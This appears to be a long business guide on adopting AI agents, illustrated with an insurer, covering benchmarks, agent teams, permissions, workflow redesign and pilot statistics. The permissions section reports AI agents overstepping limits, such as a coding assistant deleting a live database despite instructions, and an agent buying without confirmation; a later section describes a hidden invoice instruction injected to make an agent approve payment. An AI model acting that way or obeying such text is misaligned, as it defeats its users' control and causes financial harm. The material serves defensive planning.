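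Rewording a request without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", made some models fail. The most common rule violations in the airline tasks were wrong charges and refunds.

### Why the tests disagree

AI agents look highly capable on some benchmarks and useless on others. Much of the difference comes from how the tests define success.

Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* covers company workflows in eight areas and counts a job as done only if the databases end up correct. Claude Fable 5 has the best score, at 51.1%, even though the test gives agents the tools that each job requires. An average over all eight areas would be of little use to an HR department, because results vary widely by area. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported success rates of 58% on email and 53% on file storage, but only 28% on IT service and 26%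 on human resources, where more rules apply.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is the newest version of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. A judge compares two models' documents without knowing which model wrote which, and the results are converted into ratings like those used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the usual formula implies that it would beat a model rated 1600 about 82% of the time. The top six are too close together to separate reliably. These ratings are useful for choosing between models, but they don't compare models with people. The benchmark also has no pass mark, so the better of two documents may still be too poor for any manager to approve.

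Some tests mix the two approaches. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects, judges mark each requirement as pass or fail, but assess the quality of the analysis and presentation by comparing the work with another model's. A model can therefore be rated higher than its rivals on analysis and presentation and still miss a requirement hidden in one of the source files.

The Remote Labor Index, first published in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as product animations and architectural plans, and counts a success only if a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent at launch completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. Several generations of models have come out since, so that score is out of date, but it shows how far results can fall when a test requires a finished product in an unfamiliar format.

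Tests can also contain errors. Princeton's HAL page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the test's 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradict the airline's policy. The highest accuracy is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 without known problems. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, still lists unsolvable tasks among the original's faults, along with a scoring method that inflates some models' scores.

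The test closest to an insurer's own work is to run an agent several times on each of 50 of its old claims and compare the results with the correct final records. That is a better use of the insurer's time than trying to reconcile these numbers.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide a large job among several agents, with one as manager. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams often do less checking than an agent working alone, even though there are more agents to notice a problem.

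In the main experiment, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, and ran most setups about 30 times.

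With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the two weakest. In a second experiment, on a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. So a team's good result on one job is weak evidence of how well it will do on the next.

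The researchers blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each agent finished its own part, but the teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or fix it once they noticed. In the sepsis experiment, these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

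Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only sometimes. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

The study covers only Anthropic's models, and the impossible goals make it an extreme case. But the insurer could easily end up with the same arrangement. If one agent reads letters, another checks cover, a third drafts replies and a fourth prepares payments, all four can do their work correctly while nobody deals with the flooded flat downstairs. An agent or a person has to be responsible for the whole claim, and for expensive claims it should be a person.

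### Permissions, confidential data and hostile documents

An agent may act against its instructions, so a company should also limit what the agent has permission to do. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it, and another in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. If an agent must never delete claims, the insurer should give it an account that can't delete them.

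The agent should have its own account rather than borrow one from a manager who has collected access to everything over 15 years. A separate account also lets the insurer see which changes the agent made and shut the agent off without locking out an employee.

**Confidential data** can leak without any attack. If an agent writes 40 claim letters in one session, details of the first customer's injury may still be in its input when it writes the fortieth. Starting each claim with an empty input prevents this. Retrieval should also return only documents that the person asking is allowed to see. Otherwise, an agent that helps all staff could quote the salary list to any of them. The input usually goes to the model's supplier too, so the contract must state how long the supplier can keep it and whether the supplier can train models on it.

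**Hostile documents** are the newest of these risks and the hardest to remove. A fraudster could add a line to a repair invoice, in white letters on a white background, saying that a manager has approved it and the insurer should pay today. A person wouldn't see the line, but the model would receive it with the rest of the text. Because the model receives its instructions and the documents as one sequence of tokens, it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the insurer's orders from the fraudster's. Developers train models to ignore such text, but if a fraudster sends 200 invoices, a model that ignores it 99% of the time will still follow it in two of them on average.

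The damage depends mostly on what the agent can do after it has been fooled. The most dangerous agent reads documents from outside, has access to confidential data and can send messages or money out of the company. Removing any one of these abilities reduces the risk a lot. For example, the agent that reads invoices could have no access to email or payments.

Good scores on reliability tests don't cover this risk. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks and tested only ordinary faults and variations.

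### A ladder of authority

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies demand more reliability as they give an agent more autonomy, and that they set minimum scores it must reach before it leaves a pilot. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but far too unreliable to work unsupervised. One way to apply this is to grant authority in four steps.

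| Level | Example | What the insurer should show first |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Find the policy and the payment history | The agent's account opens only the records it needs, and one customer's data doesn't turn up in another's file |
| Propose | Draft a decision and the changes to the claim record | The agent finds the right facts on old claims, and staff catch most of the errors planted in its proposals |
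| Act reversibly | Change a claim's category, hold a builder's appointment | Repeated runs end with the right records and no unexpected changes, planted hostile documents fail, and staff have practised undoing the agent's work |
| Act irreversibly | Pay a claim, send a refusal | A long record at the level below, spending limits that software enforces, an acceptable cost for the errors that remain, and a named person who answers for them |

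The levels should apply to actions, not to agents. The same agent can file letters by itself, propose payments and have no access to staff records.

Companies will be tempted to call too many actions reversible. Changing a claim's status can look harmless but also send the customer an email, so the insurer has to try the action in a test system to see what else it does. The insurer can also move some actions down a level, as the one-day delay does for payments.

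Insurers can roughly calculate how long the agent's error-free record needs to be. If staff check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 error-free claims. This only works if the checks would have caught any errors, and a clean record on 3,000 burst pipe claims doesn't show that the agent can handle its first house fire claim. For payments above a few thousand dollars, many insurers will never collect enough evidence, and the agent should continue to propose payments rather than make them.

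The record also applies to only one combination of model, instructions, tools and company rules. When the supplier replaces the model or the insurer adds a rule to its claims system, the agent should go back down a level until it passes the same tests again.

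## Adding a model to an existing workflow or building around it

Suppose the insurer signs a contract with every builder who repairs its customers' homes, and each contract takes ten working days. A lawyer spends the first day drafting it. The draft then waits four days for a second lawyer's review and two for the finance department's approval. The builder takes two days to reply, and collecting the signatures takes one more.

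The insurer could use a language model here in three ways. The smallest change is add-on use, in which the insurer adds a model to an existing workflow without changing its steps or roles. Here, the model would draft clauses for the first lawyer. In a redesigned workflow, the insurer changes steps or roles because a model is available. For example, the model could compare each contract with the insurer's standard terms, and contracts that match could skip both reviews. The third option is a new product, such as a website that sells small builders instant contracts to use with their own customers.

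### Why a faster draft barely shortens the process

If drafting takes one day of a ten-day process and a model cuts drafting time by 80%, the whole process takes 9.2 days, which is only 8% shorter. Even instant drafting would save just 10%. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* gives a similar example with ten equal steps, where doubling an employee's speed at one step shortens the whole process by 5%.

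Faster drafting can make the process slower. If contracts become easy to draft, managers will probably ask for more of them. A reviewer who can handle 20 contracts a week and now receives 22 falls behind by two every week. After ten weeks, a new contract waits a week longer than before.

Redesign saves more because it removes waiting. A standard contract that skips both reviews takes 3.2 days with the faster draft. If 60% of contracts are standard, the average falls from 10 days to 5.6. The other 40% may also move faster because the reviewers have less to read.

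But most of that saving doesn't need a language model. The insurer could give builders a fixed template and let unaltered copies skip review, which would cut the average to 6.4 days. The model is most useful when a builder sends back a marked-up copy and someone has to work out whether the changes matter. A company that compares its new workflow only with the old one will credit the model with savings that came from dropping a step.

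Most of the ten days a contract takes is waiting, so the percentage saving in time understates the percentage saving in labour. If the lawyers and finance staff put 11 hours of work into a contract, and eight of those go on drafting, an 80% saving on drafting removes 58% of the labour. The add-on should appeal much more to an insurer that wants lower legal costs than to one that wants its contracts sooner.

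### Factories and electric motors

People who favour redesign often cite the history of electric power, which the economist Paul David made famous in a 1990 article. Pethokoukis (2023) recounts in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories in 1900, about two decades after the first power stations opened. They didn't provide half until the 1920s.

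*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes how American factories adopted electricity. In the older plants, water or steam power turned long shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Many owners first used electricity for group drive, in which each motor turned a section of shaft that powered several machines. They often just added the motors to their existing equipment.

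In the 1920s, firms building new factories switched to unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine. They could then arrange the machines on one floor, in the order that materials passed through them, and change one department without stopping the whole plant. The buildings could be lighter because the walls no longer had to support overhead shafts. US manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

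Group drive is the add-on in this story, and unit drive is the redesign. The story illustrates how a technology can spread for years before it brings much benefit, but it is weaker evidence for rushing into redesign. Owners had good reason to wait because replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electricity also doesn't explain the whole surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and employers were hiring more selectively and reorganising jobs.

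An insurer can also rewrite its approval rules for much less than it costs a manufacturer to knock down a building, so a delay of several decades seems unlikely this time.

### Why improving one decision may not help

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call an improvement to an existing procedure a point solution. Gaskell writes in *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change* that a company can adopt one without changing the system around it. A system solution changes the surrounding system too. Point solutions correspond roughly to adding a model to an existing workflow, and system solutions to redesigning the workflow around it. According to UX Magazine's summary, Goldfarb thinks companies prefer point solutions partly for political reasons, because they are easier to approve and unlikely to threaten anyone important.

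*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out when a point solution is enough. A shop, for example, has to decide what to recommend to each customer and what to stock. Without AI, it stocks its bestseller and recommends it to everyone, which is right for 60% of customers. Then it gets an AI system that perfectly predicts what each customer wants.

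In one kind of shop, the two decisions pay off separately. Say a good recommendation is worth $100, and having the recommended product in stock is worth $50, because some customers will buy a second-best product if it arrives tomorrow. In the other kind, such as a service that posts clothes to people who return whatever they dislike, the shop earns $200 if both decisions are right and nothing otherwise. With these invented figures, the average value per customer is:

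| | Decisions pay off separately | Both must be right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $110 | $120 |
| AI for recommendations only | $130 | $120 |
| AI, and the warehouse sees the predictions | $150 | $200 |

Better recommendations help the clothing service most once the warehouse staff know what to expect, and don't help at all while the warehouse keeps stocking the bestseller. The insurer could have the same problem if the model tailors payment terms to each builder but the payments team still pays everyone after 30 days.

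The calculation assumes perfect predictions and free communication, though connecting two departments is usually the expensive part. Still, it suggests that before buying an add-on, it is useful to ask who else would have to act differently for the better output to be worth anything.

### The productivity J-curve

Redesign takes time and money before it brings benefits. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that much of this spending goes on things that national accounts measure badly, such as new processes and staff training. If the insurer's lawyers spend three months writing standard terms, they finish fewer contracts and appear less productive, because the value of the terms isn't counted. Later, when the terms make everyone faster, measured productivity growth is higher than actual growth, so a graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs,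 like a J. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted the hidden investments connected with computer hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

In that account, the dip is largely a measurement problem. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, also found real losses, using US Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses covering 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of AI use had 1.33% lower productivity, even after adjusting for many other differences. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers.

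Using a second method, meant to separate cause from coincidence, McElheran and colleagues estimated a loss of about 44% for plants whose use of AI depended on having staff with the right skills. They had estimated around 60% in a version of the paper from eight months earlier, so the size of the estimate deserves little trust. It is more believable that there was a loss, because the other methods also showed losses.

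Early adopters that survived grew faster later, on average. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Older plants had much of the loss, and roughly half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had been working.

This was industrial AI from before ChatGPT, in factories where changing one machine can disrupt the whole line. Using a language model to draft clauses doesn't leave a backlog of half-finished goods, so an add-on in an office probably causes a much smaller dip. But offices could easily lose good habits too. An insurer that lets standard contracts skip review may stop tracking how many later cause disputes, because the reviewers used to do that.

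### What an office assistant changed

The best evidence on add-on use comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that the British government departments also tested. Copilot puts a language model into programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft recruited 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the 7,137 workers got the assistant, and the researchers followed everyone for about six months using records from the software.

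On average, workers with access used the assistant in 41% of weeks. Use depended more on the employer than on the person's earlier work patterns, and ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. In the table, regular use means use in at least half of the weeks.

| | Average before the trial | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email per week | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
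| Time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email, per week | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Email conversations replied to per week | 13.6 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Time in Teams meetings per week | 5.2 hours | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Time from start to finish of a shared document | 288 hours | −42 hours | −73 hours |
| Time from start to finish of other documents | 158 hours | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
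| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The figure people quote is 3.6 hours, a cut of 31%, but it is probably too high because the calculation credits the whole saving to regular users, and occasional users probably saved some time too. As with Alibaba's assistant, a buyer should budget using the effect of access, which is 1.3 hours. Part of that 1.3 hours may come from how Microsoft measures time on email. The measure includes gaps of up to 15 minutes between messages, so people who deal with their email in fewer, denser sessions will seem to save time even if they read and write just as much.

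People used the assistant most in meetings, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change how they handle their own inbox, but need others to agree before they can shorten a meeting. Their companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), suggests that summaries may instead have made meetings more useful, so people moved more work into them. The first explanation fits somewhat better, since the kinds of meeting people attended hardly changed.

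The trial can't show what would happen if a whole department had the assistant. The median participant had one close colleague with access. Having more such colleagues made no significant difference, but even in the half of the sample whose close colleagues had more access, only 37% of those colleagues had the assistant.

Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the assistant. A bigger problem is that nobody measured the quality of the work or what people did with the time they saved. Even if the insurer's lawyers each save 1.3 hours a week on email, a contract may still wait four days for review.

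Today's agents can do much more than summarize an inbox. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, run three or more agents at once at some point in a given week. It also cites *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a paper on the theory of automation, for the finding that AI raises productivity most when it can do several adjoining steps. This makes sense because a model that does three steps in a row needs one check instead of three, although that check has to catch the errors from all three.

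Johnston and colleagues also found that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI produced 13 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI sells the product, and text is only an input to legal work. The company's lawyers probably did not settle 13 times as many contracts.

### More code but few extra releases

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks because researchers can count the output of each stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI now use it privately.

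The tools came in three generations. The first completed the line a programmer was typing, the second wrote code alongside the programmer, and the third worked alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting them.

| Stage | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
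| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but this comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because the 30% leaves out the newest agents. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that those agents can't release software themselves, so the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases. With only the first two generations of tools, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

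Demirer and colleagues blame the stages people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and people's work at the next. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so 0.25 means extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. If A is the output of the earlier stage, H is human effort at the next, and both have equal weight, the next stage produces (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling A while H stays the same then raises output by only 21%, and unlimited code raises it by 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but with H fixed, output has a ceiling at any elasticity below one.

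The number of new applications has risen in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. The new applications may be worse, or people may need time to find them.

These results have limits. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have done so just as a busy project began, though the researchers matched them on earlier activity and found no sign of diverging trends. The data come from public projects and exclude most software that companies write for themselves. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, so counting releases could understate the gain, but releases would have to be much larger to account for the gap between 140% and 30%.

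A company can respond by moving people to the slow stages, as Demirer recommends. It can also do less work at those stages, which is roughly what happened at the software company that doubled its pull requests while people reviewed a smaller share of them. Both responses look like a successful redesign from outside the company.

### The startup experiment

The best evidence for redesigning work around AI comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), an experiment with 515 startups in an online training programme. Every startup got free use of leading models and technical training, so access to AI can't explain the results. In weekly workshops, a randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. The rest studied general advice for entrepreneurs, such as how to test a business idea.

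In one case Nielsen describes, collecting payments from customers took eight steps, with clerks carrying information between a spreadsheet, accounting software and a bank's website. Helping a clerk write the reminder emails faster would have changed little. The startup FazeShift had AI carry the information through every step and left people to deal with exceptions.

The startups that studied these cases found 44% more uses for AI (8.8 on average, compared with 6.1), mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside capital, but their demand for labour didn't change.

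These are impressive results for a few hours of workshops. The 1.9 is the effect of access to the workshops, and it mixes redesigned workflows with new products. The researchers randomised the examples that founders saw, and founders in both groups could redesign whatever they liked. According to the trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the workshops also encouraged founders to put AI into their products. People often misdescribe the results. Nielsen, for example, says that startups that redesigned their workflows earned 90% more than those that mainly sped up tasks.

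The revenue gains were also largest among the top tenth of startups. If 95 of the 100 startups in each group earned $1,000 each, and the other five earned $20,000 each in one group and $55,000 each in the other, the second group would earn 1.9 times as much even though 95% of its startups gained nothing. The real distribution was surely less extreme, since the treated startups were also more likely to have customers, but a typical founder shouldn't expect revenue to nearly double.

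The sums involved were probably small too. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, highlights the success of one startup that went from nothing to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. The registration lists revenue as a secondary outcome and defines demand for capital as what founders expected to need, not what they raised. A founder who has just studied companies that grew with little capital might well lower that estimate without having saved any money.

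### Would it work in a large, old company?

The median startup in the experiment had four people, who could agree on a new workflow quickly, and few of the startups had much of an old one to replace. The insurer is more like the owner of a factory that still works. It already has lawyers whose jobs consist of reviewing contracts, a finance department with its own rules, and software that requires both approvals.

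*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. Those built around AI had 25% fewer people, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, yet investors valued them at comparable levels. But these firms had that structure from early on, and valuations reflect what investors expect in the future. An established company that cut the same jobs would also lose people who know its unwritten rules. Surveys in which the most successful companies report redesigning workflows don't prove that redesign helps either, because successful companies can afford more of it.

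The search for uses is probably the part of the experiment that transfers best to large companies. They also tend to start with the tasks at hand, and showing managers detailed examples from other firms costs little. There is no good reason to expect the insurer to earn anything like 1.9 times the revenue. One contract can double a new startup's sales, but the insurer's revenue depends mostly on how many people buy policies, and faster contracts with builders won't change that number much.

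The insurer could try a redesign in one region or for one type of repair, with a small team that has authority over every step. That gives it some of a startup's freedom without dismantling a process that works.

### When redesign fails

Electronic medical records are a cautionary example from before generative AI. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, describes research by Dranove and colleagues on hospitals that adopted them. Some hospitals cut their costs after several years. Hospitals in places with few health IT workers had bought the same kind of technology but lacked the people to rebuild their work around it. Even six years after adoption, they had substantially higher costs and little benefit.

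Klarna decided it had automated too much for some customers, while the older factories in the Census data failed by dropping routines they still needed.

Reviewers often do more than their job title suggests. The insurer's second lawyer may be the only person who notices that three departments are about to hire the same builder for the same week. If standard contracts skip the lawyer's review, nobody would notice the overlap, because the model processes one contract at a time. Before removing a step, the insurer should ask the people who do it what they have caught in the past year, including problems outside their official duties.

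### Choosing between the three

| | Model drafts clauses | Standard contracts skip review | Insurer sells instant contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | Days or weeks | Months | Months, then more to find customers |
| What limits the gain | The nine days that don't change | How many contracts are standard | Whether anyone buys |
| What a mistake does | A reviewer may catch it | The insurer signs a bad contract that nobody read | Many customers sign the same bad clause and blame the insurer |
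| Cost of reversal | Cancelling the licences | Finding reviewers again | Supporting contracts already sold |
| Dependence on the supplier | Low, since lawyers can draft without it | Moderate, since a new model needs fresh tests | High, since the supplier sets a major cost and could sell a rival product |

The add-on is a sensible first choice when the task itself is expensive or when nobody yet knows how often the model is wrong. It can also prepare for a redesign, because while the reviewers still read everything, the insurer can record what they change and which contracts they pass without changes.

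The insurer can put the figures from that record into the cost equation to see whether a review is worth keeping. Suppose a review costs $150 and catches an $8,000 mistake in one out of 100 standard contracts. It prevents an average of $80 of damage per review, so the insurer should drop it for those contracts. The insurer should repeat the calculation when a model drafts the contracts, since the model may make different mistakes.

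Redesign is the better choice when most of the time goes on waiting and hand-offs and the company can reliably separate easy cases from hard ones. The insurer should keep the old route open for contracts that don't fit, and also send a few randomly chosen standard contracts through it, so that at least one lawyer still knows how to do the review if the company has to reverse the change.

A new product needs a different justification, because saving time isn't enough to make anyone buy it. The insurer knows about insurance and repairs, but builders can already get a contract from a general-purpose assistant in a minute. The product makes sense only if the insurer can offer something the assistant can't, such as insuring the job from the moment both sides sign.

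### Buying or building

A company can buy a finished product, such as contract software with a model inside, or build its own software around a supplier's model. There is little good evidence on which works better. In a 2025 report from MIT Media Lab's Project NANDA, which Nielsen considers very weak, only 5% of custom AI tools had succeeded, while 40% of respondents had succeeded with general-purpose ones. These figures are also weak support for buying over building, because custom tools usually attempt harder work than a chat assistant does, and a company can buy them as well as build them.

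Buying is faster, and the supplier fixes faults and replaces old models. Building costs more at first and suits work that depends on the company's own rules. If a product costs $144,000 a year, and the insurer's own version would cost $200,000 to build and $60,000 a year to maintain, building pays for itself after about 2.4 years. Several generations of models will come out in that time, and the product may improve faster than the insurer's version. Coding agents reduce the building cost, but they help less with the review, testing and upkeep that follow, as the GitHub results suggest.

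For the builders' contracts, a mixture seems best. Many suppliers sell a decent drafting assistant, so the insurer has little reason to build one. Its own rules decide which contracts skip review, and most are simple, such as a limit on the contract's value. The insurer should write those rules as ordinary software and call a model only to compare a contract's wording with the standard terms.

If the insurer builds its own system, it still depends on a supplier, because it rents the model. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns against committing to one AI provider too early, because a different one may suit the company better within a year. The insurer can protect itself by keeping in its own files its standard terms, its instructions to the model and a few hundred old contracts marked with the correct decisions. It can then test a rival model on those contracts before the current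 supplier's licence is due for renewal. If it buys a finished product, it should make sure its agreement with the supplier lets it take the records of past decisions when it leaves.

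## How to run a pilot and measure the result

Suppose the insurer receives 1,500 complaints a month. A complaints handler reads each one and writes a half-page summary, and a manager uses the summary to decide how to respond. The insurer wants a model to draft the summaries. Handlers would still read every complaint, but they would correct a draft instead of starting from a blank page. (The insurer's figures in this pilot are invented.)

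It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, because a model that can't summarise old complaints isn't ready for a trial with staff. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* similarly advises funders to match the evaluation to the product's stage of development and not to ask for proof of impact too early.

### Record the baseline

The insurer should record how long handlers spend on each summary, how often managers send one back and how often customers complain again. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, recommends planning these measurements early. Companies can switch on AI tools so quickly that they lose the chance to measure the old process.

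The baseline should include human error. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI-drafted notes and found six omissions. Six physicians had written 36 notes for the same cases without the model, and 21 of those left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items weren't very important. It could also mean that physicians routinely overlook something important, so somebody should judge the importance of each item separately.

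The insurer defines a serious error as one that could change the manager's decision, such as leaving out an injury. It checks 300 old summaries against the complaints and finds serious errors in 12, or 4%. With a sample that size, the true rate could be from about 2% to 7%.

### Build a test set from real complaints

A test set is a fixed collection of past cases, here 300 complaints, on which the insurer can try any model. The insurer picks 200 at random and adds 100 that are rare or hard, such as handwritten letters and messages that mention an injury only in passing. It marks the hard ones so that it can score them separately.

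Old files often need work before they are useful. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which covers a pilot involving real-world tests by over 30 companies, advises against expecting test data to be fit for purpose. The insurer should use each complaint as it arrived, including bad scans, and remove anything staff added later, because the model can work out which facts mattered if, for example, the file contains the final decision.

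Suppose the model makes serious errors on two of the 200 ordinary complaints and 12 of the 100 hard ones. That is 4.7% of the test set, but if only 5% of real complaints are hard, the expected error rate in normal use is about 1.6% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 12%). Because the error rate on hard complaints is 12%, handlers should keep summarising those themselves.

The people who write the model's instructions will keep adjusting them until the model does well on the complaints they can see, so they should see only half of the test set. Somebody else should keep the other half for a final test.

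### Have two people grade the same summaries

Two experienced handlers grade 100 summaries separately, without knowing which ones a model wrote. Suppose both accept 88 summaries and both flag four for a serious error, while each flags four more that the other accepts. They agree on 92% of all the summaries, but on only four of the 12 that at least one of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. Each grader flags 8% of summaries, so they would agree on about 85.3% by chance alone (0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08). They actually agree on 92%. Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible above chance, (92 − 85.3) / (100 − 85.3), or about 0.46. That is too low for a trial that depends on counting rare errors. The graders should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definition of a serious error and grade a fresh sample.

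### Run the model silently

For the next month, software sends every new complaint to the model and stores the drafts where handlers and managers can't see them, so a bad draft can't hurt anyone. New complaints reveal problems that old files don't, such as attachments the model can't open.

Suppose the graders check 300 randomly chosen drafts of complaint summaries and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors is then below about 1% with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none in 300 drafts would be only 4.9% (0.99 to the power of 300). At 1,500 complaints a month, a 1% rate would still mean 15 summaries with serious errors. A single error in the sample would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. If the graders miss three in ten serious errors, finding none would only support a limit of about 1.4%.

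The silent run also helps the insurer estimate how much of the model's work people will need to check. Accuracy alone doesn't determine this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Assign complaints at random

A silent run can't measure time saved because nobody uses the drafts, so you need a trial with a comparison group. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians with an AI scribe cut their median time in patient records by 2.0 minutes per appointment, but colleagues without one also cut theirs by 0.4 minutes. Comparing only the scribe users' times before and after would have overstated the scribe's effect.

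Even a comparison group can mislead if people aren't assigned to the groups at random. The median time scribe users took to complete a visit's record fell from 24.4 hours to 17.3, while their colleagues' rose from 16.9 to 17.7. The users started out much slower than their colleagues, so some of their seven-hour improvement might have happened without the scribe.

The UK guidance suggests randomising who gets access, when they get it or who receives encouragement to use it. It also describes randomising individual cases, which suits the insurer best. Software gives each new complaint an even chance of coming with a draft. Handlers have to switch between two ways of working, which may confuse them, but each handler contributes cases to both groups. The insurer must count every complaint in its assigned group, even if the handler ignored the draft.

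The graders check the final summaries, as the manager would see them. To tell an error rate of 4% from one of 2%, the insurer needs this many complaints in each group:

n = 7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). Telling a 4% rate from a 3% rate would take about 5,300 complaints per group.

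Time is much easier to measure. If the time per summary has a standard deviation of 12 minutes, about 90 complaints per group are enough to detect a five-minute saving. This may be why so many pilots report time saved but little about errors. With 90 complaints per group, the insurer would miss a doubling of the error rate from 4% to 8% about four times out of five, so finding "no significant increase in errors" in a pilot that small is almost no evidence that errors didn't increase.

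Randomising handlers instead of complaints would take more complaints, because a careless handler makes many of the errors in one group. If each handler deals with 57 complaints and errors cluster only slightly (a correlation of 0.02 within each handler's complaints), the trial needs about 2,400 complaints per group, which means over 40 handlers in each group instead of 20.

The insurer should also decide in advance how to average the times. Suppose drafts lengthen a ten-minute summary to 15 minutes and shorten a 60-minute one to 45. The two percentage changes average to a 12.5% increase, but total time falls by 14%. Lijo recommends comparing totals, since that is what managers ask about. He shows that the slowdown in METR's experiment with experienced programmers is either 19% or 24%, depending on this choice.

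Before the pilot starts, the team can write down the main measures, the sample size and the result that would justify a rollout. This prevents people from choosing the most flattering figure afterwards. The UK government (2026) now expects this kind of preregistration in its own evaluations, in proportion to the project. Preregistration also stops a manager from ending the trial as soon as the results look good. If the insurer tests for a difference five times during the trial and stops at the first significant result, the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 14%.

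### Pair each measure with one that can contradict it

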